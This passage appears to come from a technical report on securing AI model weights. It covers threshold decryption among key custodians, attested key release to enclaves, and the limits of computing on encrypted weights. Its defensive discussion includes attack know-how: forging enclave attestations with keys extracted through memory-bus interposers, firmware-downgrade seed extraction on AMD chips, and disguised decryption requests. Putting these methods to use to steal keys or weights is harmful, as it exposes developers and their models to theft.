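Even if all the custodians conspire, they can't decrypt without the server's share. But the server has to keep that share through every restart, so a developer with a hundred servers must guard it on all of them. The one-time key, by contrast, leaves nothing on the server to steal between loads.

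### A fresh quorum for every load

Every unwrapping needs new partial results from k custodians, so a thief can't wait for one approval and then use it all night, as they could with a persistent card set in an HSM. But k custodians have to be available whenever a server restarts. If each of five custodians is offline 1% of the time, independently of the others, fewer than three are available for about five minutes a year. A fault in a shared cloud provider could take all five down for much longer.

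Each custodian keeps its own log of the requests it answers. A thief who controls two of the five custodians still needs an answer from an honest one, whose log will contain the request. This addresses Casa's complaint that a rebuilt key doesn't show who helped to rebuild it, because the evidence is no longer on the one machine that a thief would want to capture. To be useful, a log entry should include a fingerprint of the wrapped data key, the recipient's public key and the time. Someone then has to compare the entries with the list of servers that actually restarted.

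The custodians' machines have the same weaknesses as ordinary servers, including swap files and crash dumps, but a dump from one custodian contains only one share.

### Catching a wrong partial result

A faulty or dishonest custodian can send a wrong answer. If custodian 3 returns 8 instead of 6, the recipient computes 13⁷ × 8⁵, gets 6 instead of 18 and ends up with the data key 9 instead of 3. AES-GCM decryption of the weights then fails, but the recipient can't tell which custodian was at fault. *Maximal Extractable Value (MEV) Protection on a DAG* (2022), a paper on blockchain transactions, notes that a single malicious party can trivially make decryption fail this way. With five custodians the recipient could try all ten groups of three, but with many custodians there are too many combinations to try.

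In Shoup and Gennaro's scheme, each custodian proves that it used its real share without revealing the share. At setup, everyone learns each custodian's public value, which is 2 to the power of its share, modulo 23. Custodian 3's share is 5, so its public value is 9, the remainder when 2⁵ = 32 is divided by 23. The custodian has to show that the same exponent turns 2 into 9 and 16 into 6. It does this with a method by Chaum and Pedersen, which has three steps.

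1. The custodian draws a random number, say 8, and sends 2⁸ and 16⁸, which leave 3 and 12.
2. It receives a random challenge, say 3.
3. It answers with 8 + 3 × 5 = 23, which leaves 1 modulo 11.

The recipient checks that, modulo 23, 2¹ equals 3 × 9³ and 16¹ equals 12 × 6³. The products reduce to 2 and 16, so the proof is valid. With the false result 8, the second product would be 12 × 8³, which reduces to 3, and the check would fail. A cheating custodian can prepare for only one challenge, so it succeeds with probability 1 in 11 here and about 1 in 2²⁵⁶ in a group of the size used in real systems. In practice, the custodian computes the challenge as a hash of the other values and sends everything in one message.

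### Requests from the wrong caller

A custodian can still do damage by correctly answering the wrong request. With plain ElGamal, a thief can hide which file a request is for. Suppose the custodians would refuse to help the thief with u = 16 but accept requests for other files. The thief multiplies 16 by 2⁵, which gives 6 modulo 23, and sends 6 instead. The custodians don't recognise it, and their results combine to 3. The thief divides 3 by 13⁵, which is 4 modulo 23, and gets the mask, 18.

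*Tandem* (2018) splits a key between a user and a central server, and uses the same technique to protect the user's privacy: the server can't tell which message it is helping to decrypt. For a model developer, hiding this from the server defeats both the access rules and the logs.

Shoup and Gennaro's scheme blocks this. The program that encrypts the data key attaches a label, which might include the model's name and the servers that may load it, and a proof tied to the label and to u. A thief who changes the label or u would need the secret r to produce a new valid proof. Each custodian checks the proof before computing anything.

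The check must come before decryption. Many ordinary ciphers decrypt first and discard the result if it fails the check, but in threshold decryption an attacker who controls a custodian would already have seen the partial results. A simpler scheme, in which the sender only proves that it knows r, might also be safe, and several papers had claimed that it was. Shoup and Gennaro didn't break it, but they showed that the usual way of proving it secure fails, because the running time of the proof's simulation can double with each request the attacker makes.

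A thief can send the genuine wrapped data key with its genuine label and ask for the answer to go to the thief's own machine. No proof attached to the ciphertext prevents this, so the custodians have to verify who is calling. Each should check independently, because if all five rely on a scheduler to identify server 12 as the caller, a thief who controls the scheduler can open every file. The custodians can also require evidence of the recipient's hardware and software before they answer.

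*Thetacrypt* (Barbaraci, Schmid and colleagues, 2025), an open-source library of threshold schemes, leaves these decisions to the surrounding application. In the deployment the paper recommends, each custodian's decryption program takes requests only from an application in the same security domain, such as the same physical machine. The thief then has to deceive or take over k separate applications, but a single bug may be enough if the developer installs the same software on all of them.

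### Why the custodians don't decrypt the weights

In *Adaptively Secure Threshold ElGamal Decryption from DDH*, Das, Ren and Yang timed several schemes on one thread of an Apple M4 processor. They used a threshold parameter of 64, so the recipient combines 65 partial results.

| | Plain threshold ElGamal | Shoup–Gennaro | Das and colleagues' version of Shoup–Gennaro |
|---|---|---|---|
| One custodian computes its partial result | 0.8 ms | 1.9 ms | 3.9 ms |
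| The recipient checks and combines them | 101 ms | 107 ms | 182 ms |
| Size of one partial result, with proof | 224 bytes | 224 bytes | 288 bytes |

The last column gives the overhead of a stronger guarantee. Shoup and Gennaro's proof covers only an attacker who chooses which custodians to compromise before the system starts. The version by Das and colleagues has a proof that also covers attackers who choose as they go, as real attackers do. Their work doesn't describe an attack on the older scheme.

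All these times are negligible for a single data key. If combining time grows in proportion to quorum size, a quorum of three would need about 5 milliseconds to combine its partial results with the Shoup–Gennaro scheme. Threshold decryption of the weights themselves would take prohibitively long. Two terabytes of weights contain 62.5 billion 32-byte pieces, and at 1.9 milliseconds each, one thread would take almost four years to compute one custodian's partial results. A thousand threads would take about 33 hours, and each custodian would have to send 14 terabytes. One server can decrypt the same weights with AES in about six minutes.

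Barbaraci and colleagues therefore use the threshold scheme to encrypt only a symmetric key, which in turn encrypts the data. Varying the data from 256 bytes to 4 kilobytes had no significant effect on response time. Their Shoup–Gennaro implementation worked most efficiently at 64 requests a second when there were seven custodians, each with one virtual processor, and any three could decrypt. With 127 custodians, any 43 of which could decrypt, the most efficient rate fell to 2 requests a second. Spreading the custodians over four regions, from Frankfurt to Sydney, slowed responses but didn't change these rates. At 64 requests a second, seven custodians could serve a hundred restarting servers in under two seconds.

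Custodians could also hold shares of the data key and compute AES jointly, so that even the data key never appeared whole. But they would have to run a much more complicated protocol over the whole file, and the gain would be as small as with decryption inside an HSM, because the server would still end up with readable weights.

### NIST's call for threshold schemes

NIST has not yet standardised threshold decryption. In January 2026 it published a call for proposals, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026), to collect specifications, working code and measurements that can inform later recommendations. This is a more modest aim than standardisation, which is how Barbaraci and colleagues describe NIST's wider project. Submitters must prove their schemes secure against custodians who actively cheat, and give technical arguments for security against attackers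 who choose which custodians to corrupt as the attack proceeds.

Teams first had to present a preview of their plans. The third and last round of preview talks ended on 13 October 2026. NIST lists 60 entries from the three rounds. Of these, 40 include signatures and only seven include public-key encryption, the category that covers threshold decryption. Two other entries are for AES in threshold form.

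The call set 19 October 2026 as the deadline for complete submissions, and NIST expected to publish its first report around 2027. NIST has since said that it will confirm the deadlines only after the third round, and it had not yet published the submission template. For now, a developer who wants threshold decryption has to rely on published schemes such as Shoup and Gennaro's and on research code, and should pay for an independent review of both.

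Quantum computers are another reason for caution, because a large one could calculate an ElGamal private key from the public key. NIST plans to disallow by 2035 the public-key encryption methods in its own standards that have this weakness. Someone who copies the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key today could keep them until such a machine exists and then decrypt them. Several of the seven encryption entries aim to resist quantum computers. Amber and Adamas use lattice problems, and THQC applies threshold decryption to HQC, which NIST is already standardising.

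Brandão and Peralta allow hybrids, which combine an older method with a quantum-resistant one so that the result is secure as long as either one is unbroken. A developer could wrap the data key under threshold ElGamal and again under a quantum-resistant key kept whole in an HSM. A thief who broke into the HSM would still need a quorum of custodians, and an attacker with a quantum computer would still need the HSM's key. However, every load of the weights would then require both the HSM and the custodians.

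## Releasing shares only to attested hardware

Before sending a share or a partial result, a custodian has to decide whether the requesting machine should have it. The server's name and login are weak evidence, because a thief who takes over the server gets both. With attestation, the custodian checks a processor-signed statement identifying the chip and the program running in its enclave. If that program is the combiner, it can reassemble the key inside the enclave, where the server's kernel and administrators can't read it.

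### From request to key

Suppose each of the five custodians is a program with a written policy. The policy lists the measurements of the enclave programs it accepts, the permitted chips, their minimum firmware version, and the files they may open. Any three custodians can rebuild the wrapping key.

1. The server starts the combining program in an enclave. The program asks each custodian for a nonce, a random number that the custodian will accept only once.
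2. The enclave generates a temporary key pair and keeps the private half in its own memory.
3. For each custodian, the enclave hashes the nonce together with the temporary public key. The hardware copies this hash into a statement, adds the measurement, the firmware version and the chip's identifier, and signs it.
4. The custodian follows the signature back to the chip vendor's root certificate, recomputes the hash and compares the rest with its policy.
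5. If everything matches, the custodian encrypts its share to the temporary public key and sends it.
6. When three shares have arrived, the enclave combines them and unwraps the data key. It then erases the shares, the wrapping key and the temporary private key.

The server's operating system relays these messages but can read only ciphertext. It can block them, which stops the load but reveals nothing.

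Each check in step 4 blocks a different attack.

| What the custodian fails to check | What a thief can then do |
|---|---|
| that the signed hash covers the public key | forward a genuine statement along with their own public key |
| that the nonce is its own and recent | reuse an old statement whose temporary private key has leaked |
| the signature | write the statement themselves |
| the measurement | run a program that copies the shares out |
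| that debugging is off | run the approved program and watch its memory |
| the chip's identifier | run the approved program on a computer they own and can open |

The mistake in the first row is realistic. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) distinguishes connections where the enclave's signed statement covers the server's certificate from weaker ones where it covers only a nonce. With the weaker kind, an attacker in the middle can reuse the statement in their own connection and read the traffic on both sides.

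The enclave program also has to withstand a hostile host. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that an attacker on the server controls what arrives over the network and can feed malformed data to any network client inside the enclave, such as the one that connects to the KMS. They recommend building the enclave image from an empty base and adding only the libraries it needs, which are very few for a combiner.

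The same steps work with threshold decryption, except that the server receives partial results instead of shares. A developer who restarts servers often should prefer this combination, because otherwise each server would briefly hold the whole wrapping key every time it loads the weights.

### What one key service checks, and what five check

In the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a single KMS holds the whole wrapping key and makes all of these checks. NVIDIA's design for running a model on someone else's hardware works the same way. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, a key-release service sends the model key to the confidential virtual machine once attestation passes. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised attestation or key-release administrator among the threats the design doesn't cover.

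The stolen AWS administrator account in the example by Pattern Labs and Anthropic is a threat of this kind. Attestation doesn't stop it, even if the policy allows only an enclave with one particular measurement to decrypt. The thief edits the policy to add their own account and can then use any computer to have the data key unwrapped, without forging a statement or breaking into the enclave.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the KMS.

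| Where the KMS runs | Advantage | Remaining or added risk |
|---|---|---|
| the cloud provider's own service | built-in support for checking enclaves | a stolen administrator account, or the provider itself, can open the weights |
| a machine that the developer owns | a stolen cloud account can't edit the policy | the developer must write the KMS and its attestation checks correctly, and secure the connection to it |
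| inside the enclave that runs the model | the key never leaves the enclave | the same engineering work, plus keeping the key through a restart |

They write that the developer's own machine eliminates the risk of policy edits. That is too optimistic, because the machine also has administrators whose accounts a thief can steal.

When five custodians have separate administrators, a thief who steals one account and edits one policy gets only one share and needs two more accounts to rebuild the key. This protection is the clearest benefit of splitting the key when programs rather than people release the shares.

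The benefit disappears if three custodians share a fault. The most obvious shared fault is a bug in the code that checks statements, which has to parse certificates and signatures from several vendors. Such a bug could make every custodian accept a forged statement. Two different programs aren't enough in a three-of-five split, because at least three custodians must use the same one, and a bug in it could release enough shares to rebuild the key. The developer needs at least three programs, with no more than two custodians using any one of them. If each program independently has a 1% chance a year of an exploitable bug, the yearly chance of losing a quorum is 1% with one program and about 0.03% with three.

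The reference values, the measurements that custodians accept, can fail in the same way. If one build server compiles the enclave program and sends its measurement to all five custodians, an attacker on that server can insert malicious code and have all five approve it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a reproducible build as one way to detect this. Every stage, from compiling the code to packaging the enclave image, produces the same bytes each time, so anyone can repeat the build and compare the results. Each custodian's owner can then calculate the measurement from the source code instead of accepting it from the developer. All five still depend on the source code being sound.

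The chip vendor is harder to diversify. The five custodians can run different software at different companies, but they all examine the same server, whose processor comes from one vendor, and all trust that vendor's signature.

| What a thief compromises | One KMS | Three of five custodians, same software and reference values | Three of five custodians, separate software and builds |
|---|---|---|---|
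| one administrator account | opens the weights | no use | no use |
| the code that checks statements | opens the weights | opens the weights | no use, if only one program has the bug |
| the server that builds the enclave program | opens the weights | opens the weights | no use |
| the chip vendor's attestation | opens the weights | opens the weights | opens the weights |

A list of approved chips can change the last row, as the physical attacks below show.

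### Tools that divide the release

Google's Split-Trust Encryption Tool (STET) divides the decision to release the key between two key management services (KMSs), one inside Google Cloud and one outside. Google Cloud's *Split-trust Encryption Tool* presents this as the last of five levels of protection. At the fourth level, a KMS requires attestation from a confidential virtual machine, so stolen login credentials are not enough to decrypt the data, but the KMS operator could still decrypt it after obtaining the ciphertext. At the fifth level, the two operators would have to collude and obtain the ciphertext.

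STET splits the data key itself with Shamir's scheme and wraps each share under a key in a different KMS. Each KMS keeps only its one wrapping key, however many files the developer encrypts. This avoids the main drawback of layout A, in which custodians collect new shares for every file. STET also has much of the benefit of threshold decryption without the unusual mathematics, since no single key opens every file and so no machine can rebuild one. When a custodian changes, though, the developer has to replace the wrapped shares for every file, whereas with threshold decryption the existing wrapped data keys stay valid.

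With only two key services, both must be working. If each is offline 1% of the time, independently of the other, the developer can't load a model for a total of about a week each year. STET also lets a developer create more shares than are needed to rebuild the key. Requiring any two of three services reduces the downtime to about two and a half hours a year.

The outside service should decide independently whether to release its share. Thales (2021) says its key manager for this role can verify attestations and refuse any request that lacks one. But if both services accept a token signed by Google instead of the chip's own statement, both rely on Google's verifier. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* on a security assessment from spring 2025, Google's Confidential Space also works with Intel's Tiber Trust Authority, a separate verification service. This gives a developer a second verifier,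 but if the processor is made by Intel, that verifier is not independent of the chip's manufacturer.

Confidential Space, which runs a chosen program in a locked-down confidential virtual machine, can also serve as an enclave combiner. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview* describes a set-up in which several owners hold shares of a private key, and only an authorised program in such a machine assembles it. This protects the key from each owner and from the machine's operator. But as with layout B on any other combiner, the assembled key decrypts everything encrypted under it, so a flaw in the program puts all that data at risk.

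### Who approves each load

Suppose a developer has a hundred servers that each reload a model once a week, and three people each spend five minutes approving every load. The approvals take 25 hours of staff time a week. People who approve a hundred nearly identical requests soon stop reading them, and a thief's request would look like the others. Human approval of every load works for a model that the developer loads a few times a year.

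When the weights are loaded often, programs can check each request while people approve the rules. The quorum signs a policy that names the permitted measurements, chips and files, and each custodian program accepts a new policy only with three valid signatures. A thief who steals an administrator account can't add a rule, because the account doesn't have the approvers' private keys. The policy should also carry a version number and an expiry date, so that the thief can't reinstall an old policy that the quorum signed.

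If an administrator can replace the custodian program with one that skips the signature check, using a program only moves the problem. People are also less likely to notice an unusual request. A quorum that meets for each load might ask why a server needs a model at three in the morning, but a program checks only what is in its policy.

If programs hold two of the five shares and people hold the other three, every quorum of three includes at least one person. A single on-call engineer can then approve a restart at night, and a thief who takes over both programs still needs a share held by a person. A system other than the one that made the request should show the engineer the server's name and the reason for the restart.

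Keeping the key service offline between loads also limits when a thief can act. Suppose a stolen login works for one day before somebody cancels it. If the service is always online, the thief can use the login at once. If the service is online for one two-hour session a month, the chance that a session overlaps with that day is about 4%. Pattern Labs and Anthropic don't specify whether a person or a program connects the service.

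Connecting an offline custodian automatically gives much less protection, because a thief who can make a server request a load can also bring the custodian online. The trigger should come from somewhere the server can't reach, such as a maintenance schedule or a phone call. With a three-of-five split, keeping three custodians offline is enough, because the other two can't reconstruct the key. The developer then connects one more custodian for each session.

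### Updates, old versions and rollback

Any change to the enclave program changes its measurement, even the correction of a single line. The custodians therefore have to approve the new version before the servers can use it, which makes an urgent security update slower. A normal update could go as follows:

- The custodians' owners build the new version and compare measurements.
- The quorum signs a policy that accepts both versions for a week.
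- The servers restart with the new version.
- The quorum signs a policy that accepts only the new version.

The last step is easy to forget because the system works without it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attacks, in which a thief starts a retired version of the enclave that has a known flaw. The enclave image isn't secret, so the thief may well have a copy. The processor correctly reports the old measurement, the custodians accept it, and the thief uses the flaw to take the key from the enclave's memory.

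With several custodians, an update takes effect in stages. Under a three-of-five split, the new version works as soon as three custodians accept it, and the old version stops working as soon as three refuse it. Under a two-of-five split, the developer would need four custodians to refuse a version to retire it. A lower threshold makes loading more reliable but makes old versions harder to retire.

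A developer could avoid frequent policy changes by having the custodians accept any program the developer has signed. But then anyone with the signing key can approve a program alone, and the custodians will keep accepting every old signed version unless they also check version numbers.

#### Old firmware that passes for new

The chip's firmware can have flaws too, so a custodian should set a minimum version and refuse older ones. This works only if old firmware can't report a newer version. AMD's server processors ensure this with a chain of hashes that starts from a secret seed in the chip. In simplified form, the signing secret for version v is the seed hashed 255 − v times. Firmware at version 20 can hash its secret once more to get the secret for version 19, but it can't reverse a hash to get the secret for version 21. A thief who breaks into version 20 can therefore sign only as version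 20 or older.

The seed has to stay hidden, but Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to extract it from EPYC Milan, the first AMD generation with this design. Their attacker has full control of the host and can rewrite the chip that stores the server's firmware, for example through the board's management controller.

The researchers started with a flaw that let them run their own code on the small security processor that signs AMD's attestation statements. AMD had mentioned the flaw in a 2021 bulletin without giving technical details. The researchers then found that AMD had blocked software from reading the most sensitive fuses, which store permanent values in the chip, but hadn't properly blocked writing to them. One of their two methods writes a new public key into the fuses, so that the chip accepts malicious firmware with a high version number.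 The other changes the seed's fuses and recovers the seed bit by bit. With the seed, an attacker can sign a statement for any firmware version.

Shen and Qin reported the second attack to AMD in April 2026. AMD's expert replied that no action was necessary, since the attack depends on the flaw disclosed earlier. A custodian still has reason to worry, because AMD can't change the faulty start-up code in existing chips, and an attacker can put the old firmware back on a machine they control. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, so a developer can avoid the demonstrated attack by leaving that generation off the list of accepted processors. Accepting only listed individual chips wouldn't be enough, because an intruder on one of the developer's own Milan servers could extract the seed remotely.

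### Physical attacks on enclave memory

In 2025, three groups of attacks showed that someone who can open a server can defeat its enclaves with cheap equipment. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. They exploit the fact that server processors encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, as long as the encryption key doesn't change.

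This can let an attacker who sees only ciphertext recover a secret that a program uses to look up entries in a table. To sign an attestation statement, Intel's signing program multiplies a point on a curve by a secret number, handling a few bits of the secret at a time. It first fills a table with one entry for each possible value of those bits. If it takes four bits at a time, the table has 16 entries, and the interposer records their 16 ciphertexts as the program writes them. Each time the program then reads an entry, the attacker matches its ciphertext to one of the 16 and learns four bits of the secret. A 256-bit secret takes 64 lookups. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted an Intel key this way from a single signing operation.

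| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the equipment | $50 | under $1,000 | under $1,000 |
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| What the interposer does | redirects protected addresses to memory the attacker controls | records memory traffic | records memory traffic |
| Access | brief physical access | physical access | physical access and control of the kernel |
| Result | reads and writes the memory of Intel SGX enclaves and breaks AMD's attestation | an SGX attestation key in 45 minutes | an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine, and signing keys from inside an AMD confidential virtual machine |

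The figures for the two DDR4 attacks come from two SecurityWeek articles, *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device* and *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Chuang and colleagues, who bought old measuring equipment second-hand, report that earlier work put the cost of recording memory traffic at about $170,000. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) includes a description of TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. The Battering RAM device can stay inactive until somebody flips a switch, so a server can pass its start-up checks with the device already installed. Its designers say it could be used by rogue cloud employees, data-centre technicians, the police and anyone who handles memory modules in transit.

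Intel and AMD don't intend to fix this. Intel responded to Battering RAM and WireTap that its memory encryption isn't meant to stop such attacks and that it wouldn't issue a vulnerability number. It added that an integrity mode on its newer processors helps against redirected addresses. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) kept that position for DDR5. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. AMD plans no mitigation for TEE.fail, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, it gave the same answer to a report from some of the Battering RAM researchers.

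The vendors say the operator must guard the building. This is reasonable for a developer with its own data centre, but it means that an enclave doesn't replace an HSM's protection against physical attack. An HSM's casing is designed to resist someone who holds it, whereas an enclave runs in a server whose memory slots are designed for easy access.

#### Two ways to steal a split key

A thief who attaches an interposer to the combining server can read the shares or the wrapping key as the enclave uses them. Chuang and colleagues carried out a similar attack on Secret, a blockchain network whose validators all keep the same master key in their enclaves. They extracted one validator's private key from its enclave and used it to get the master key.

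The other method doesn't require going near the developer's servers. The thief buys a server with a genuine Intel processor, extracts its attestation key at home and uses it to sign a false statement containing the approved measurement and the thief's own public key. Each custodian sees a valid Intel signature, a recent nonce and the approved measurement, and unknowingly sends its share to an ordinary computer. Three custodians give no more protection than one, because they all accept the same forgery. The thief still has to reach the custodians over the network, pass any login they require and have the encrypted weights.

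The same forgery can extend to the accelerators. Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and ran GPU workloads without protection. A custodian should therefore require proof that the accelerator is genuine and that it is attached to the enclave requesting the key.

The custodian can stop the forgery from a purchased server by checking the chip's identifier. The chip vendor's certificate ties each attestation key to one chip, so a statement signed with a stolen key still identifies the chip that the key came from. Sakurai, of the Japanese company Acompany, proposes that the server operator sign a certificate for each of its own chips, and that the custodian compare the identifier in the statement with the one in that certificate. In his tests on Intel machines, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. The operator can also cancel the certificate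 of a server that it sells or suspects, without waiting for the vendor.

Other schemes serve a similar purpose but have more restrictions. AMD offers special attestation keys to cloud providers, and Intel has its own format for ownership certificates, which covers only Intel's enclaves. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of chips and their locations, and its members must vote on additions. A developer that loads weights on its own servers doesn't need a shared register, because the policy that the quorum signs can include the list of chips. If a single certificate key approves the chips instead, that key needs the same protection as the policy, because anyone who steals it can approve their own server.

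Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own servers. A list of approved chips doesn't stop them, because a technician with three minutes at an approved server can install an interposer on it. To guard against this, the developer needs locked rooms, two people present whenever someone opens a server, and a check of the memory slots before the server returns to service. Threshold decryption or STET's arrangement also helps, because the technician then gets only one file's data key. But that key belongs to the model running on that server, and the technician could also try to steal its weights.

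### A key that never leaves the enclave

For models that would be most dangerous in the wrong hands, RAND's report on securing model weights recommends a design that seems to leave no room for custodians. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the report calls for three assurances at SL4 and SL5, its two highest levels: the enclave must be protected against physical attacks, the key that encrypts the weights must be generated and stored inside it, and its code must be specified in advance, audited and signed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that this effectively requires a KMS inside the enclave that runs the model.

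A key that never leaves the enclave can't leak from a custodian, a cloud account or a combiner, and no policy would send it elsewhere. But splitting a key among custodians requires shares outside the enclave, and any quorum of those shares could in principle rebuild the key on an ordinary computer.

When an enclave restarts, for example after a power failure, it loses the key along with the rest of its memory. Unless it can recover the key, the encrypted weights stay unreadable permanently. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that some virtual-machine enclaves have neither persistent storage nor a secret random source that gives the same values after a restart. They mention keeping the key in the encrypted memory of an enclave that always stays on, though this further complicates the engineering. A developer could run several such enclaves in different buildings and have a running one check a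 restarted one's attestation before giving it the key. Secret's validators did something close to this with their master key. Because the enclaves all hold the same key, an attacker who broke into one would expose it for all of them.

Custodians can instead hold shares of the key only as a recovery copy. The enclave that generates the key also splits it and encrypts one share to each custodian's public key, so no person or server outside the enclave acts as the dealer. In normal operation, the enclaves pass the key among themselves and the custodians do nothing. If every enclave goes down, three custodians release their shares to a new enclave by the protocol described above. On a strict reading, this breaks RAND's rule, because the shares are outside the enclave. But a developer who refuses any recovery copy must either keep another copy of the weights elsewhere or accept that a power failure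 could destroy the only key to a model that was expensive to train.

| | Custodians release shares for every load | Enclaves hold the key, custodians hold a recovery copy |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in use | at every restart | after a total outage |
| Who can stop a suspicious load | any three of the five custodians | the operator of the enclaves |
| What a thief gets from one broken enclave | the wrapping key, or one data key with threshold decryption | the key that the enclave keeps |
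| What happens if three custodians are unreachable | no server can load the model | nothing, unless all the enclaves are down |

The 2025 attacks weaken the case for the second design on today's servers. RAND's first assurance is protection against physical attacks, but Intel and AMD exclude interposer attacks from what their enclaves are meant to resist. Until that changes, a developer who keeps the only working key in ordinary server enclaves depends on the data centre's physical security and has given up the custodians' ability to refuse.

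Threshold decryption with human custodians suits a dangerous model that the developer loads a few times a year. People can't approve each load of a model that runs on many servers every day. Keeping that model's key in enclaves removes the shares and policies that a thief could attack remotely, and the custodians can then keep the recovery shares offline. If a type of enclave turns out to be broken, the custodians can refuse to release anything to it, but they can't take back a key that an enclave of that type already holds. The developer has to shut those enclaves down and re-encrypt the weights under a new key.

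## Why decrypted weights sit in plaintext on accelerators

No matter how the custodians release the data key, the weights are in plaintext on the accelerators for as long as the model runs, because the chips need the decrypted values to do the multiplications.

### One small multiplication

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices of weights by lists of numbers that represent the user's text. Take a matrix of four weights, with 2 and 7 in the first row and 3 and 4 in the second, and the input (5, 2). The chip computes

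2 × 5 + 7 × 2 = 24
3 × 5 + 4 × 2 = 23

Now suppose the weights are still encrypted. AES in GCM mode XORs the data with a stream of pseudo-random bytes that it computes from the key. If the stream begins 105, 60, 200, 17, the four weights become 107, 59, 203 and 21, and the same multiplication gives

107 × 5 + 59 × 2 = 653
203 × 5 + 21 × 2 = 1057

Both results are useless. The only practical way to get 24 and 23 is to decrypt the weights first.

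### Computing on hidden weights

Some methods avoid giving the chip plaintext values, but they are slow, and several hide the user's data instead of the weights.

**Homomorphic encryption** uses ciphers that, unlike AES, allow arithmetic on encrypted data. The ElGamal scheme from threshold decryption allows multiplication. In the earlier example, the pair 16 and 8 encrypted the message 3 under the private key 7. Squaring both values modulo 23 requires no key and gives 3 and 18. To decrypt the result, the key holder computes the mask, 3⁷ modulo 23, which is 2, and divides 18 by it to get 9, the square of the original message. A neural network also needs addition, and the schemes that allow both operations are very slow.

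*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that puts the overhead at up to 10,000 times in both time and size. At that rate, a token (a word or part of one) that normally takes 20 milliseconds would take more than three minutes.

When a model runs under homomorphic encryption, the user usually encrypts the prompt, and the server multiplies it by unencrypted weights. This keeps the prompt secret from the server but leaves the weights readable. A developer could encrypt the weights instead, but the answers would then be encrypted too, and the key that decrypts them would also decrypt the weights. Custodians could hold shares of that key and decrypt only answers, but they would have to take part in every answer the model gives.

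Multi-party computation is closer to key splitting. Two servers run by different people each hold a random-looking share of every weight, and each weight's two shares add up to it modulo 97.

| | Server A | Server B | Sum (mod 97) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 60, 15 | 39, 89 | 2, 7 |
| Second row | 88, 41 | 12, 60 | 3, 4 |

Each server multiplies its own shares by the input (5, 2). Server A gets 39 and 37, and server B gets 82 and 83. Adding A's results to B's modulo 97 gives 24 and 23, and neither server ever held any of the weights.

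The difficulty comes between multiplications, where the network applies other functions, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Modulo 97, the numbers from 49 to 96 can represent negatives, but server A can't determine from its share, 39, whether the sum of the two shares is in that range. The servers have to exchange messages to find out, for every such value in every layer. They can't show each other the intermediate results, because anyone who sees that the input (1, 0) produces (2, 3) knows that the first column of the matrix is (2, 3).

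If this method were fast enough, it would extend the protection of a split key to the running model, because a thief would have to capture both servers. Chrapek and colleagues consider it about as impractical as homomorphic encryption and give no separate figure for it.

**A partial enclave** keeps some of the work in a CPU enclave and gives the rest to an unprotected GPU. In a design called Slalom, the enclave adds random numbers to the input, and the GPU does the matrix multiplications. For the input (5, 2), the enclave might add (30, 50). The GPU multiplies (35, 52) by the matrix and returns 46 and 22 modulo 97. The enclave has already computed that the random numbers contribute 22 and 96, so it subtracts these modulo 97 to get 24 and 23, the result for the original input. The GPU never receives the user's 5 and 2, but it has all four of the matrix's weights.

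A developer could instead keep a few layers permanently in the enclave. If the enclave holds 2 of 80 equally sized layers, a thief with access to the GPU gets 97.5% of the weights and could probably train replacements for the rest at a small fraction of the original cost. Chrapek and colleagues note that the designs they reviewed that protect only part of the model were tested only on models simpler than today's language models.

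**Running a whole model in a CPU enclave** hides the weights from the machine's operator. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters in Intel enclaves. With one processor, the enclave reduced throughput by less than 10% and increased the delay per token by less than 20%. With two processors, a virtual-machine enclave reduced throughput by 12–24%. The 70-billion-parameter model needed two processors and no longer met their target of one word every 200 milliseconds, about the speed at which people read. Models with a trillion parameters are therefore too large for this approach. Intel supported the study with hardware and funding.

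| Method | Hides the weights from the machine that computes | Hides the user's data | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption of the prompt | no | yes | up to 10,000 times slower |
| Homomorphic encryption of the weights | yes | only if the user encrypts too | at least as high |
| Multi-party computation | yes, unless the servers collude | yes, if the servers also split the input | similarly impractical |
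| Enclave that disguises the input, GPU that multiplies | no | yes | not tested on large language models |
| Whole model in a CPU enclave | from the operator, but not from the processor | yes | under 10% on one CPU, but far slower than a GPU |

To run a large model at a useful speed, a developer has to put unencrypted weights on accelerators. Who can access them there remains an open question.

### From the enclave to the accelerator

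NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode that extends a CPU enclave to the GPU. The company's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how data, including model weights, travels on Hopper GPUs such as the H100 and on the newer Blackwell GPUs such as the B200.

1. A confidential virtual machine starts on the CPU. Its GPU driver and the GPU's firmware agree on a fresh session key. The GPU runs no programs until its attestation has succeeded.
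2. The loading program decrypts the weight file inside the virtual machine with the data key.
3. The driver encrypts the weights again, this time with the session key, and puts the ciphertext in a "bounce buffer". This is ordinary memory outside the enclave, which the host can read.
4. The GPU fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, the connection between the processor and its GPUs. It checks that nobody has altered the data, decrypts it and stores the result in its own memory.
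5. The GPU's cores multiply. If several GPUs share a model, they exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. Blackwell encrypts this traffic and Hopper doesn't.

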